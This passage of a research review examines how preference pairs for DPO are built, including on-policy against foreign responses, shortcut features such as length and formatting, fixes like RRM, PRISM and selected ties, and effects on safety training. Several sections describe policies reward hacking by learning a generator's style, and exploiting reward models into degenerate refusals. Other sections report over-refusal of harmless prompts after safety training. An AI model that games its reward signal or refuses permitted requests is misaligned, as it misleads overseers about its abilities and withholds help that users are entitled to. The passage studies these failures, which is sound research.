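| Study | Policy | Starting strength | Foreign responses | Labeller | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
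| Tajwar and colleagues | Small test policies and language models | Varied | Fixed preference data | Reward model trained on that data | Sampling from the policy helped, mainly when good responses were rare |
| Tang and colleagues | T5 models | After SFT | Four public datasets | Preference model trained on each dataset | Own better on all four tasks |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | UltraFeedback | PairRM | Own +9.5, foreign +3.1 |
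| Sun and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | UltraFeedback | PairRM | Own +5.6, foreign +12.7 |
| Sun and colleagues | Phi-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Pythia-6.9B | 1.8 to 5.8 | UltraFeedback | PairRM | Foreign better, but changes small |
| Pan and colleagues | Tulu 3 SFT, 8B | 12.7 | UltraFeedback prompts, several models | Skywork reward model | Adding 10% mixed-generator pairs: +4.9 with good chosen responses |
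| Matrenok and colleagues | Tulu 3 SFT, 8B, and Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.1 and 27.6 | Magpie-Air | ArmoRM | Foreign best for most methods |
| Matrenok and colleagues | The same two models | 18.1 and 27.6 | UltraFeedback | ArmoRM | Own best for most methods |
| D'Oosterlinck and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | – | UltraFeedback | GPT-4-turbo for own, existing labels for foreign | With DPO, own ahead by 2.9 and 0.9 points on two versions of a test |
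| Wang, Li and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B-it | – | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Reward model | Own 68.4, foreign 65.8 |

The quality of the foreign responses relative to the policy's own explains much of the disagreement. UltraFeedback dates from 2023, so its responses are better than Zephyr's but mostly worse than those of later chat models. When a policy's own samples beat UltraFeedback, the dataset's age may therefore be more of a reason than the value of on-policy data. The Gemma result is an exception, because the stronger model's responses had a slightly higher average reward and still did worse. Their advantage may have been too small to make up for their mismatch with the policy.

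The studies also built pairs from the model's own samples differently. Sun and colleagues used two samples per prompt, while Wang, Li and colleagues paired the best and worst of five. Two samples from a weak policy may be almost equally bad, and a small preference model may then label them nearly at random. Using only two samples and a small preference model could therefore understate how useful a weak model's own samples would be with more samples per prompt and a better labeller.

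How often the policy generates new responses matters as well. Tang and colleagues' policies generated them throughout training, so later pairs reflected the policies' improvements. In most of the other studies, the policy generated all its responses before each round began. Lanchantin and colleagues' results with outdated generators suggest that generating responses more often can account for a large part of the advantage of online training.

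Finally, the strength of regularization, $\beta$, varied more than thirtyfold, from 0.003 in some of Matrenok and colleagues' runs to 0.1 in Pan and colleagues' experiments. Sun and colleagues used 0.01, which allows a policy to move fairly far towards foreign responses. An experiment on weak models could give own and foreign pairs the same reward gap and vary $\beta$ for both. This would help show whether these models need foreign responses or only clearer comparisons.

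## Differences between chosen and rejected responses that have nothing to do with quality

Two responses that differ in quality usually differ in other ways. Some of these differences are shortcut features, meaning that they predict which response was chosen but don't make it better. The strong model's bold type in the tile-cleaning example is one example.

Curci and colleagues separate features that a policy should learn to prefer, such as correctness and safety, from features that should not affect its preferences, such as length and formatting. A feature can belong to either group, depending on the prompt. If the prompt asks for the final answer after a row of hash marks, for example, the marks are part of the task, and good data would have them in both responses.

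Shortcut features can come from the generators, the judge or the construction procedure. For example, a generator may end every answer with a summary, or a judge may favor long answers. If the construction procedure has a model revise the policy's answers, nearly all the revisions may be longer than the originals.

Sampling both responses from the policy removes only the differences between generators. If the policy uses bold type in half of its answers, each response in a pair is equally likely to have it before ranking, but a judge biased toward bold type will still choose the bold response more often. If a stronger model then revises one of the samples, the revision brings back differences between generators.

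### Measuring a shortcut

Curci and colleagues measure a yes/no feature by how well it predicts the label on its own. Let $f(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Somebody who sees only this feature guesses that the response with it is the chosen one, and tosses a coin if both responses have it or neither does. The guess is right with probability

$$\text{Acc}_f = P\big(f(y^+) > f(y^-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(f(y^+) = f(y^-)\big).$$

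Let $a$ be the share of pairs in which only the chosen response has the feature, $b$ the share in which only the rejected one has it, and $s$ the share in which both do. The coin decides the remaining $1-a-b$, so

$$\text{Acc}_f = a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a-b) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-b).$$

The feature appears in a share $p_+ = a+s$ of chosen responses and $p_- = b+s$ of rejected ones. Subtracting these removes $s$, so $a-b = p_+-p_-$ and

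$$\text{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(p_+ - p_-).$$

If the feature is more common in rejected responses, the guesser does better by guessing that the response without it was chosen, and the absolute value of the gap replaces the gap.

Curci and colleagues prove this assuming that the two models write their responses independently. The argument above doesn't need that assumption, so it also applies to edited copies, which share most of their formatting with the original.

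Suppose that model A uses bold type in 90% of its answers and model B in 30%, and that A's answer always counts as better. Guessing that the answer with bold type is the better one, and flipping a coin when both or neither have it, is then right 80% of the time. If the models use bold type independently, only A's answer is bold in 63% of pairs and only B's in 3%. The other 34% are coin flips, half of them right, which gives 63 + 17 = 80. If B uses bold type only where A does, the shares are 60%, 0% and 40%, which gives 60 + 20 = 80.

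The next table varies which response wins. Its last two rows assume that the responses are independent and that the judge picks the bold response in 70% of the pairs where only one is bold.

| Pairs | Bold in chosen (%) | Bold in rejected (%) | Correct guesses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always wins | 90 | 30 | 80 |
| A wins 80% of pairs, regardless of bold type | 78 | 42 | 68 |
| A wins half of the pairs, regardless of bold type | 60 | 60 | 50 |
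| A against B, with the judge that likes bold type | 73 | 47 | 63 |
| Two samples from a policy that uses bold type half the time, same judge | 60 | 40 | 60 |

The second row is realistic, since GPT-4o's rankings matched the size-based labels on about 80% of Geng and colleagues' pairs. Having a judge rank the responses of two unequal models would therefore reduce, but not remove, the effect of the models' habits.

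Small gaps may also matter. Under Pan and colleagues' formula for where DPO ends up, a feature's odds are multiplied by the ratio of its odds in chosen responses to its odds in rejected ones, raised to the power $1/\beta$, provided that nothing else differs. If bold type appears in 55% of chosen responses and 45% of rejected ones, and $\beta = 0.1$, its odds grow about 55-fold, so a policy that used bold type half the time would end up using it 98% of the time. Real training stops long before that point, but it would move in this direction even though guessing which response was chosen from bold type alone is right only 55% of the time.

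### What the measure can miss

An average over a whole dataset can hide shortcuts that work within one subject. Suppose the chosen generator uses more bold type than the rejected one in mathematics, and less by the same amount in programming. The two gaps cancel, so guessing the chosen response from its bold type succeeds half the time overall. But a policy can easily distinguish mathematics from programming and learn a different shortcut for each. Curci and colleagues warn of this cancellation and show that the same formula holds within each type of prompt. Several features that each predict the label weakly can also predict it well together.

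A policy may learn to rely on a feature even when it is equally common in chosen and rejected responses. Moya, Matlia and colleagues call this leakage in *Selective Tie Learning* (2026). It happens when the feature is correlated with real differences in quality. Suppose the chosen response is sometimes longer and much better, and sometimes shorter and only slightly better. Length doesn't predict the label, but the pairs that are close in quality are harder to fit, and the policy can fit them by learning to prefer short answers.

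Conversely, a model need not use every feature that predicts the label. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests separately whether a surface pattern predicts the label and whether the trained model uses it. A language model proposes patterns and writes each one as a rule that a program can check. The method keeps the patterns that predict the label in two separate parts of the data. It then edits each pattern out of some texts, preserving their meaning, and checks whether the trained model's prediction changes.

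They ran the full test on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models they had trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, although it made the odds of a contradiction about ten times higher.

The search also works on preference data. In RewardBench 2, a set of comparisons for testing reward models, it found length and formatting cues in one category, headings in another and apologetic refusals in the safety category. A person has to look at the results because a cue may predict the label for a good reason. For example, an apology followed by a refusal is often the right response to a dangerous request. The apology becomes a shortcut if a reward model learns to reward it whatever the request. Ravuru and Srivastava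 did not test whether any reward model used these cues.

### Two fixed generators against a judged pool

Curci and colleagues argue that shortcuts of this kind explain why size-labelled pairs did worse than judged data in their experiments. They started from the preference dataset for OLMo2-1B-SFT, whose developers had drawn responses from many models and had a judge rank them. Keeping the prompts, they generated new responses with two models from one family and always preferred the larger model's. They repeated this with five pairs of generators:

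- Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B
- Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B
- OLMo2-32B over OLMo2-1B
- OLMo2-7B over OLMo2-1B
- Gemma2-27B over Gemma2-9B.

They then trained several policies on each dataset with a version of DPO that divides each response's log-probability by its length, which weakens the incentive to favour long answers. The table shows the change in benchmark scores, in percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks for OLMo2-1B-SFT and seven for the other policies.

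| Policy | Judged pool | Two fixed models, average of five pairs | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B-SFT | +4.80 | −0.14 | Not tested |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B-it | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Every policy did better when trained on the judged pool than on the average fixed pair. The same was true of two more policies trained only on responses from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. One of them, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, lost 2.99 points when trained on the size-labelled pairs and gained 1.14 when trained on the judged ones.

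The policies fit the size-labelled pairs much more easily. During training, the share of pairs in which the chosen response had the higher implicit reward was about 27 percentage points greater than with the judged pool. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, because the better fit did not come with better benchmark scores. Their argument depends on the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses being the same in both datasets. But they had replaced every response, so the size-labelled pairs may also have been easier to fit because the better answer was more obvious.

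Length was an obvious shortcut in some of the pairs. Qwen3-4B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, and Gemma2-27B's was longer than Gemma2-9B's in 87%. In the judged dataset, the chosen response was longer in only 55%. But length cannot fully explain the results. OLMo2-1B-SFT lost 0.44 and 0.88 points on the two OLMo2 datasets, where the larger model's answer was longer in fewer than half of the pairs, and gained slightly on both Qwen3 datasets, where the difference in length was large.

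The team therefore looked at formatting too. For answers to school mathematics problems from GSM8K, they recorded eleven features, including boxed answers, bullet points, bold type and the number of mathematical symbols. They trained a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses by these features alone and measured its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random chosen response above a random rejected one. The AUROC was 83% for an OLMo2 dataset whose chosen and rejected responses differed little in length, and 100% for another dataset that they selected as an extreme case. Both figures cover only mathematics prompts, and there is no equivalent figure for the judged pool, so they don't show how much the pool reduced the problem.

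### More generators without a judge

In the main comparison, the judged pool has more generators and is also labelled differently. To test the number of generators separately, Curci and colleagues built another dataset without a judge. They sorted nine models into three tiers by their scores on mathematics, programming and instruction-following benchmarks. For each prompt, they picked two tiers at random, took one model from each and marked the response from the higher tier as chosen.

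Three of the four policies did better with this dataset than with the average fixed pair, as the last column of the table shows. Most of the improvement came from IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark. Qwen1.5-4B-Chat gained 9.11 points on it with this dataset but lost 0.05 with the fixed pairs. On the other six benchmarks, two policies did slightly better than with fixed pairs and two did slightly worse.

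The design also removes only part of the generators' influence. Middle-tier models supply both chosen and rejected responses, but top-tier responses are always chosen and bottom-tier ones always rejected. Chosen and rejected responses therefore still differ in any habit by about two-thirds of the difference between the top and bottom tiers. If top models use bold type in 90% of answers and bottom models in 30%, the gap is 40 points, and guessing from bold type alone identifies the chosen response 70% of the time. This may be one reason the nine-model data remained well behind the judged pool, though the judge may also have labelled individual pairs more accurately.

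A dataset with the same two generators and a judge's labels would separate these explanations. Huang and Goyal's experiment came close. Ranking the same Gemma and Mistral responses with a reward model gave much better AlpacaEval results than always preferring Gemma's. That supports the view that labelling matters, at least for two unrelated generators.

More direct evidence would come from removing a shortcut, for example by giving both responses the same formatting, and retraining. Curci and colleagues considered this impractical on a large, varied dataset, where the shortcuts differ between subjects. They have shown that the shortcuts exist and that the policies did poorly, but not that the shortcuts caused the poor performance.

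### Why Geng and colleagues found otherwise

The method doesn't always fail. On two policies, Geng and colleagues got results as good with pairs labelled by model size as with judged data. One difference between their data and Curci and colleagues' is response length. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the rejected responses were slightly longer on average than the chosen ones, so the policy could not do well just by writing more. In three of Curci and colleagues' five datasets, the chosen response was longer more than 80% of the time.

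Their generators were also closer in size. Qwen 2.5 3B is twice as large as its partner, while Qwen3-4B is nearly seven times as large as Qwen3-0.6B, and Qwen3-32B is more than fifty times as large. Two models of similar ability might also have similar habits, so quality would account for more of the difference between their responses. But a large difference in size doesn't make a pair of generators useless, since Melikidze and colleagues paired the same two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, and got the best DPO result in their comparison.

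The policies may matter more. Geng and colleagues' main policy had 8 billion parameters, and they repeated the result on OLMo-2-7B-SFT. Both had been through SFT only. Most of Curci and colleagues' policies were smaller, and most were finished chat models. A small policy might learn the formatting of a strong answer more easily than the reasoning in it. Geng and colleagues had also seen a policy get worse when both generators were far stronger than it was, as the two Gemma2 models are compared with a 1-billion-parameter policy. But weak rejected responses from Qwen3-0.6B didn't help OLMo2-1B-SFT much either.

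Training settings could also explain some of the difference. Curci and colleagues found that size-labelled pairs often caused severe losses at learning rates that suited the judged data. They extended their search to lower rates for most of the new datasets, which makes the comparison fairer, but some early runs used the original range. They regard this sensitivity as further evidence of shortcuts, but it might also mean that easily separated pairs need lower learning rates.

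No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. Training Geng and colleagues' policy on Curci and colleagues' pairs, and vice versa, would at least show whether the policy or the data causes the difference. Until then, a developer with a small policy has good reason to compare size-labelled pairs with a judged sample before relying on them.

### Recognising the generator from the text

A generator's habits matter most when a model can recognise which generator wrote a response. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how easy this is with EmoPrefer, a dataset in which people watch a video and choose the better of two descriptions of the emotions in it. Seven models wrote the descriptions in the larger version of the dataset, and the two in a pair always came from different models.

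A classifier that only counted words identified which model wrote a response with 99.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 14.3%. In source-labelled pairs, the stronger model's response is always the chosen one, so a classifier this accurate could predict nearly every label without reading the prompt.

People chose the winner of each pair in EmoPrefer, so no model won automatically, but win rates still ranged from 32% to 79% across models. The team trained a simple predictor on only the length of each description and the name of the model that wrote it. On 1,625 pairs, its weighted F1 score (a form of accuracy that accounts for both possible answers) was 65.8, compared with 66.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the text and 66.8 for one that also received video frames and sound.

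Always choosing the response from the generator that usually wins matched the human choice on 66% of pairs. On the pairs where it didn't, the trained judges still chose the usual winner's response 63% to 80% of the time. Judges not trained on these data showed a similar preference, so part of it did not come from that training.

However, one model may win more often because it describes emotions better, in which case a judge can reasonably favor its descriptions. Yang and colleagues trained another judge to ignore length and generator win rates, and its score fell to about chance. They acknowledge that this could also have removed real differences in quality. The audit still shows that a judge can match the usual score without checking descriptions against the video, so the score is a poor test of whether a judge checks them.

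They mainly recommend balancing the winners within each pair of generators when building such datasets. If A and B each win half of their comparisons, knowing which model wrote a response no longer helps predict whether it won. Balancing can discard much of the data. If A wins 80% of the time, a developer has to drop three-quarters of A's wins, which leaves 40% of the pairs. It also removes the information that A is usually better, so it suits a dataset meant to teach the difference between good and bad answers more than one meant to teach a policy to write like A. It doesn't correct for a judge's tastes either, since the judge may choose the longer response whichever model wrote it.

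### Borrowing answers from other prompts

Developers can also keep the pairs they have and add others in which the shortcut doesn't work. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) do this for reward models in *RRM*, using answers to unrelated prompts. They reason that advice about mould is good only for somebody who asked about it, while bold type looks the same under any prompt. Both responses in an ordinary pair are on topic, so a reward model could learn to reward bold type while ignoring the prompt.

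For each original pair, the method borrows the chosen and rejected responses of two other prompts and adds two kinds of comparison:

1. An answer to the prompt beats any borrowed answer. A plain answer about tiles beats a beautifully formatted one about boiling eggs, and so does the answer that had lost the original comparison.
2. Two borrowed answers tie. Under the question about tiles, a bold answer about eggs is worth no more than a plain one.

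This gives up to 14 new comparisons per original pair, eight of the first kind and six of the second. In these comparisons, any formatting feature appears equally often, on average, in the winning and losing responses. In the earlier example with rates of 90% and 30%, adding all 14 would reduce the overall gap from 60 points to 4, so guessing the winner from bold type would be right only 52% of the time.

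Liu and colleagues applied the method to a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B-it, and its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The effect on policies was larger. A policy trained with DPO using the improved reward model had a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 52.5%, compared with 33.5% for one that used the ordinary reward model.

They also offer a proof that the added data remove the influence of features that don't depend on the prompt. Its conclusion seems too strong, because the original pairs are still in the data and bold type still predicts 80% of their labels. A reward model can easily detect when both answers are on topic, so it could learn to reward bold type only then, just as a policy can learn a different shortcut for each subject. The results suggest this happens less than it could. The method's great advantage is that nobody has to know in advance which features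 are shortcuts.

### Penalising known shortcuts

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, take the opposite approach and start from a list of features. Their method, PRISM, measures properties such as length and variety of vocabulary with a program, and others, such as flattery of the user, with a judge. It then trains a reward model with the loss

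$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) - \lambda_1 K(y^+,y^-)\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \text{corr}(r, \Phi_j)^2,$$

averaged over the pairs. Here $\Phi_j$ is the value of the $j$-th feature, and corr is its correlation with the reward across a batch of responses. The similarity $K$ is close to 1 if the two responses have nearly the same features and close to 0 if they differ greatly.

Subtracting $K$ makes the reward model separate similar responses by a wider margin, so pairs in which the shortcuts can't explain the label get more weight. This effect is small even when $\lambda_1$ is at its highest value, 0.1. At that setting, a pair whose responses have equal rewards gets a weight of 0.525 if their features match and 0.5 if their features are very different. The second term, which penalises any correlation between reward and the listed features, probably has a larger effect.

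A PRISM reward model based on Llama-3 8B scored 87.8 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the same base model with ordinary training and 84.2 for RRM, which used a different base model. On RM-Bench, a harder test that varies the style of correct and incorrect answers, the PRISM model's rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery, while an ordinary reward model's scores were strongly correlated with length.

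Ye and colleagues also used reward models to label pairs of a Gemma policy's own samples for DPO. PRISM's labels led to higher AlpacaEval win rates than labels from an ordinary reward model or RRM. Sampling from the policy can't prevent shortcuts in these pairs by itself, because any shortcut must come from the labeller.

Style can still matter, however, when the correlation is near zero. PRISM had the best average on RM-Bench, at 71.0%, but it was right only 46.9% of the time on the hardest comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Guessing would give 50%, and another reward model reached 53.0%. The choice of features is also questionable, because it includes a judge's ratings of creativity and helpfulness, and a reward model's scores should correlate with helpfulness.

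### Teaching the policy to be indifferent

Both of these methods change the reward model, but DPO doesn't have one. Moya and colleagues instead add ties to the policy's training data. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in a shortcut feature, such as the numbered, bold answer about tiles and the same words in plain text. Each response is labeled as chosen half the time, so the policy can fit the pair only by giving both responses the same implicit reward.

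If the policy's implicit rewards for the two responses differ by $m$, the average DPO loss on the tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\big],$$

and its slope with respect to $m$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(m/2)$. At $m = 0$ the slope is zero, so a policy that is already indifferent learns nothing from the tie. At $m = 0.2$ it is 0.05 and at $m = 2$ it is 0.38, close to the maximum of one half. A tie is therefore most useful when it involves a feature that the policy has already learned to reward.

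The team therefore chooses ties by the absolute value of $m$. They first train a policy on the original pairs and compute $m$ for every tie in a pool. They then train a new policy on the original pairs plus the ties with the largest absolute values. For policies whose log-probabilities are a weighted sum of features, they prove that no other rule based on $m$ alone does better on average, under certain assumptions about the pool. A second rule, which takes more computation, also estimates how each tie would change the policy's reliance on shortcuts.

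They built shortcuts into two tasks and used them to test both rules on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In the first, the model recommended one of two hotels. Quality depended mainly on price, distance and star rating, but seven other details, such as the age of the building, also predicted the better hotel in the training data. In the second, the safer of two responses was always better and usually contained more emojis. The test data reversed the shortcuts, so a policy that relied on them would do badly.

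| Training data | Accuracy on hotels (%) | Accuracy on emojis (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs plus 500 random ties | 74.6 | 59.3 |
| Original pairs plus the 500 ties with the largest reward differences | 92.1 | 68.4 |

The simple rule did about as well as the more resource-intensive one on the hotel task and better on the emoji task. On the hotel task, 300 ties selected by the simple rule gave better results than 750 random ones. This advantage shrank as the number of selected ties approached the whole pool.

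The savings may not be worth much if ties are easy to make, because computing the reward differences requires a policy already trained with DPO, and the team then trained a second one from the start. Making the ties is the harder problem. Removing emojis leaves the advice unchanged, but shortening an answer usually removes something useful, and a tie between a full answer and a worse short one would teach the policy to ignore a real difference in quality. Moya and colleagues acknowledge they have not solved this for natural preference data. For now, ties are most practical for features that a program can change without altering the content, such as bold type, headings and emojis.

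## Effects on safety behaviour

Safety training can fail in two ways, each measured by its own rate. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts to which the model gives a response judged harmful, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests it refuses. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so neither rate means much without the other.

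Most chat models refuse in a few stock phrases. Two refusals sampled from one policy may therefore be nearly identical, while a classifier may be able to tell two models' refusals apart by wording alone. Choosing where the responses come from thus takes more care in safety training than in ordinary chat training.

### The policy's own samples against a stronger model's

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained six base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. SFT came first, on 50,000 examples from UltraFeedback and 50,000 from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset in which people had compared pairs of responses. The team then ran DPO for three passes over 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts and built the pairs in seven ways. In three of the datasets, a reward model picked the best and worst responses from a set:

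- several samples from the policy
- one response from each of the six models (the peer pool)
- responses from the six models, GPT-4o and four larger open models (the all-model pool).

The fourth dataset consisted of SafeRLHF's original pairs, in which other models wrote both responses and people labelled them. In the last three datasets, the rejected response was always a sample from the policy. The chosen response came from GPT-4o, from a larger open model or from the responses that people had preferred in SafeRLHF. Nobody checked that it was safer than the policy's sample.

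The test used 100 prompts from AdvBench, a set of direct requests for harmful help, such as writing a script that exploits software vulnerabilities. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows the attack success rate in per cent.

| Pairs | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
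| Own samples | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 | 14.3 |
| All-model pool | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 22.2 |
| Human-labelled | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 | 25.7 |
| Peer pool | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o over own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 53.8 |
| Larger model over own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 54.8 |
| Human-chosen over own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 56.5 |

The policy's own samples gave the lowest rate for all six models. With 100 prompts, each rate has a standard error of up to 5 points, so chance could explain the 3-point gap between own samples and the all-model pool for Qwen2-7B, but not the 40-point gap between own samples and the GPT-4o pairs for Llama-3.1-8B. Harmful prompts from HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic dataset, led to the same conclusion. The full table of safety results omits the models before DPO, so it is unclear whether the GPT-4o pairs made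 them less safe or only failed to make them safer.

The source of the responses did not seem to affect general ability. For this comparison, the team built the pairs from 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and tested the policies on five benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.56 to 0.58, depending on the training dataset, and Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.63 with every dataset.

These averages hide differences on individual benchmarks. When Mistral-7B-v0.3 was trained to prefer GPT-4o's responses over its own, it scored 0.50 on TruthfulQA and 0.37 on MMLU, compared with 0.39 and 0.43 when it trained on its own samples. The benchmarks are also a poor measure of how well a model writes an answer. Other teams found most of the differences between response sources in chat, so the contrast between safety and everything else may be smaller than it appears here.

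### Pairs that are easy to tell apart

When the chosen responses came from GPT-4o and the rejected ones from the policy, the DPO loss dropped almost to zero within the first few training steps. When both came from the policy, the loss fell slowly and stayed fairly high.

A low loss means that training has nearly stopped. If a pair has loss $L$, its weight in the DPO gradient is

$$1 - e^{-L}.$$

When the loss has fallen to 0.01, the weight has shrunk from one half to about 0.01. The policy therefore learned little more from the GPT-4o pairs after those first few steps, even though training made three passes through the data.

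Wang and colleagues interpret the fast drop as reward hacking. In their view, the policy learned to recognize GPT-4o's style instead of learning what makes a response safe. To measure how easy the two sides are to tell apart, they trained a linear classifier to predict which responses were chosen. Such a classifier describes a response $y$ by a list of numbers $\phi(y)$, gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

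$$P(\text{chosen} \mid y) = \sigma\big(\langle w, \phi(y)\rangle + b\big).$$

A dataset is linearly separable if some choice of $w$ and $b$ gives every chosen response a score above 0.5 and every rejected one a score below 0.5. For the GPT-4o pairs, the classifier gave nearly every chosen response a score close to 1 and nearly every rejected one a score close to 0. The scores of chosen and rejected responses overlapped much more for the policy's own samples.

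The team then plotted attack success against the classifier's loss for all six models and all the ways of building pairs. Attack success was high when the loss was very low and lowest when the loss was moderate. It rose again when the loss was highest, where the classifier struggled most to separate the chosen and rejected responses, perhaps because the responses in each pair differed too little in safety or the labels were unreliable.

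Whether separability is a problem, however, depends on which features distinguish the chosen responses from the rejected ones. If every chosen response were a refusal and every rejected one complied, a classifier could separate them by the word "cannot", but the pairs would still teach the policy to refuse.

To find the responsible feature, Wang and colleagues removed three candidates, one at a time, from the pairs in which a human-chosen response was preferred to the policy's own. The 51% baseline in these tests matches the one for Llama-2-7B.

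| Change to the pairs | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 51 |
| Chosen and rejected responses have similar average lengths | 49 |
| No stray formatting, such as list symbols and speaker labels | 60 |
| Both responses in a pair equally relevant to the prompt, as rated by GPT-4 | 53 |

None of the changes removed the effect. The policy's samples were much longer than the human-chosen responses, but the length control matched only the averages, so length could still predict the label in many individual pairs. Removing one feature also leaves all the others, and word choice alone can identify a generator, as it did in the emotion descriptions that Yang, Ma and colleagues studied. The controls rule out simple explanations based on a single feature, but the policy may still have learned to tell the sources apart.

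### Unlike sources or unchecked labels?

Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own outputs, but their table supports a narrower conclusion. Training on human-labelled pairs, in which neither response came from the policy, gave an average attack success rate of 25.7%. This is less than half the rate for pairs that preferred GPT-4o's response to the policy's own, and it closes about 70% of the gap in attack success rate between those pairs and the policy's own samples.

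The human-labelled pairs and the human-chosen-over-own pairs both use chosen responses from SafeRLHF and differ only in the rejected response. Replacing the foreign rejected response with one of the policy's own samples raised the attack success rate of every model by between 27 and 37 points, from 27% to 64% for Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests that foreign text is not the main cause of harm, since using less of it should then have lowered the rate.

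One explanation is that the chosen and rejected responses became too different. The policy's own sample is always the rejected response, so training can lower the loss by making everything the policy usually writes less likely, which would include its refusals.

The other explanation is that many labels were wrong. Suppose a user asks which household cleaners produce a poisonous gas when mixed. The policy declines to answer, and the stronger model names the products in a warning. A careful rater might well prefer the refusal. In a source-labelled pair, the warning is automatically labelled as preferred, so DPO makes the refusal less likely. All six models had already undergone SFT on 50,000 safety examples, so at least some of their samples were probably refusals of this kind.

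The three datasets with high attack success share both problems, and the other four have neither to the same degree. A reward model labelled the two pools, and the same model's responses could appear on either side. Having a reward model choose between GPT-4o's response and the policy's would help to tell the explanations apart, because it would correct the labels without changing the generators. Wang and colleagues describe this variant, but their full table of safety results doesn't include it.

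The policy's own samples still did better than the peer pool for every model, although the same kind of labelling produced both datasets. The difference averaged 14 points, compared with 40 points between the policy's own samples and the GPT-4o pairs. This is the best evidence in the study that responses from the policy itself are useful for safety, but it comes from one set of DPO settings and a reward model that the paper doesn't name.

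### What the attack success rate leaves out

The ranking of the datasets also depends on how the attacks are scored. Wang and colleagues report a second measure, which counts an attack as successful unless the answer contains a typical refusal phrase. On this measure, the all-model pool had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for the lowest, for all six models. Its average was 36%, compared with 54% for the policy's own samples.

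The keyword measure is the cruder of the two. Mistral-7B-v0.1, trained on human-labelled pairs, had an attack success rate of 90% on the keyword measure but 4% when GPT-4o judged the answers, so most of its answers were neither stock refusals nor very harmful. The all-model pool includes finished chat models, and training on their responses may have taught the policies standard ways to refuse. In one example, the response from the policy trained on the all-model pool opens with an apology and a statement that it can't complete the task. The response from the policy trained on its own samples describes the request as inappropriate for the platform, and GPT-4o scored this response as safer.

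GPT-4o's scores can also make a model damaged by training look safe, because an answer that makes no sense isn't harmful. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) trained a Llama-3.1 model with DPO at $\beta = 0.01$. The quality of its answers collapsed, and they concluded that its attack success rate was no longer informative about safety.

More seriously, Wang and colleagues did not report over-refusal for any of their policies. Cherednichenko and Klypa measured it after training base models from eight families on SafeRLHF's own pairs, using XSTest and OR-Bench, two sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. DPO made the models much harder to attack, but they refused harmless requests more often and wrote worse answers. Some of Wang and colleagues' safest policies may have the same fault.

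Both the data and the training objective affect this trade-off. Cherednichenko and Klypa's objective, Suan, adds a penalty when the probability of either response moves away from its value under the reference model. On the same pairs, it prevented attacks about as well as DPO, with less over-refusal and better answers. Foreign pairs therefore do not fully explain the over-refusal seen after DPO.

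In the safety experiments of *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026), policies trained with reinforcement learning did poorly even though they generated all the training responses themselves. A learned reward model scored the responses, and the paper attributes the poor results to the policies exploiting that model and settling into degenerate refusals. Adding a fixed set of preference pairs to the training reduced the problem. These are not DPO results, but they give a reason to combine the policy's own responses with others when the scores come from an imperfect reward model.

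### When both responses are refusals

In an experiment by Razin and colleagues, DPO on the policy's own responses made two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, less safe. Both models already refused most harmful requests, and the training was meant to make them refuse more. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, the model to be trained wrote two responses, and a judge labelled each as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, the PairRM preference model picked the better one.

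After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Helpfulness can't explain the drop, because no pair rewarded it. Whenever one response refused and the other didn't, the label favoured the refusal.

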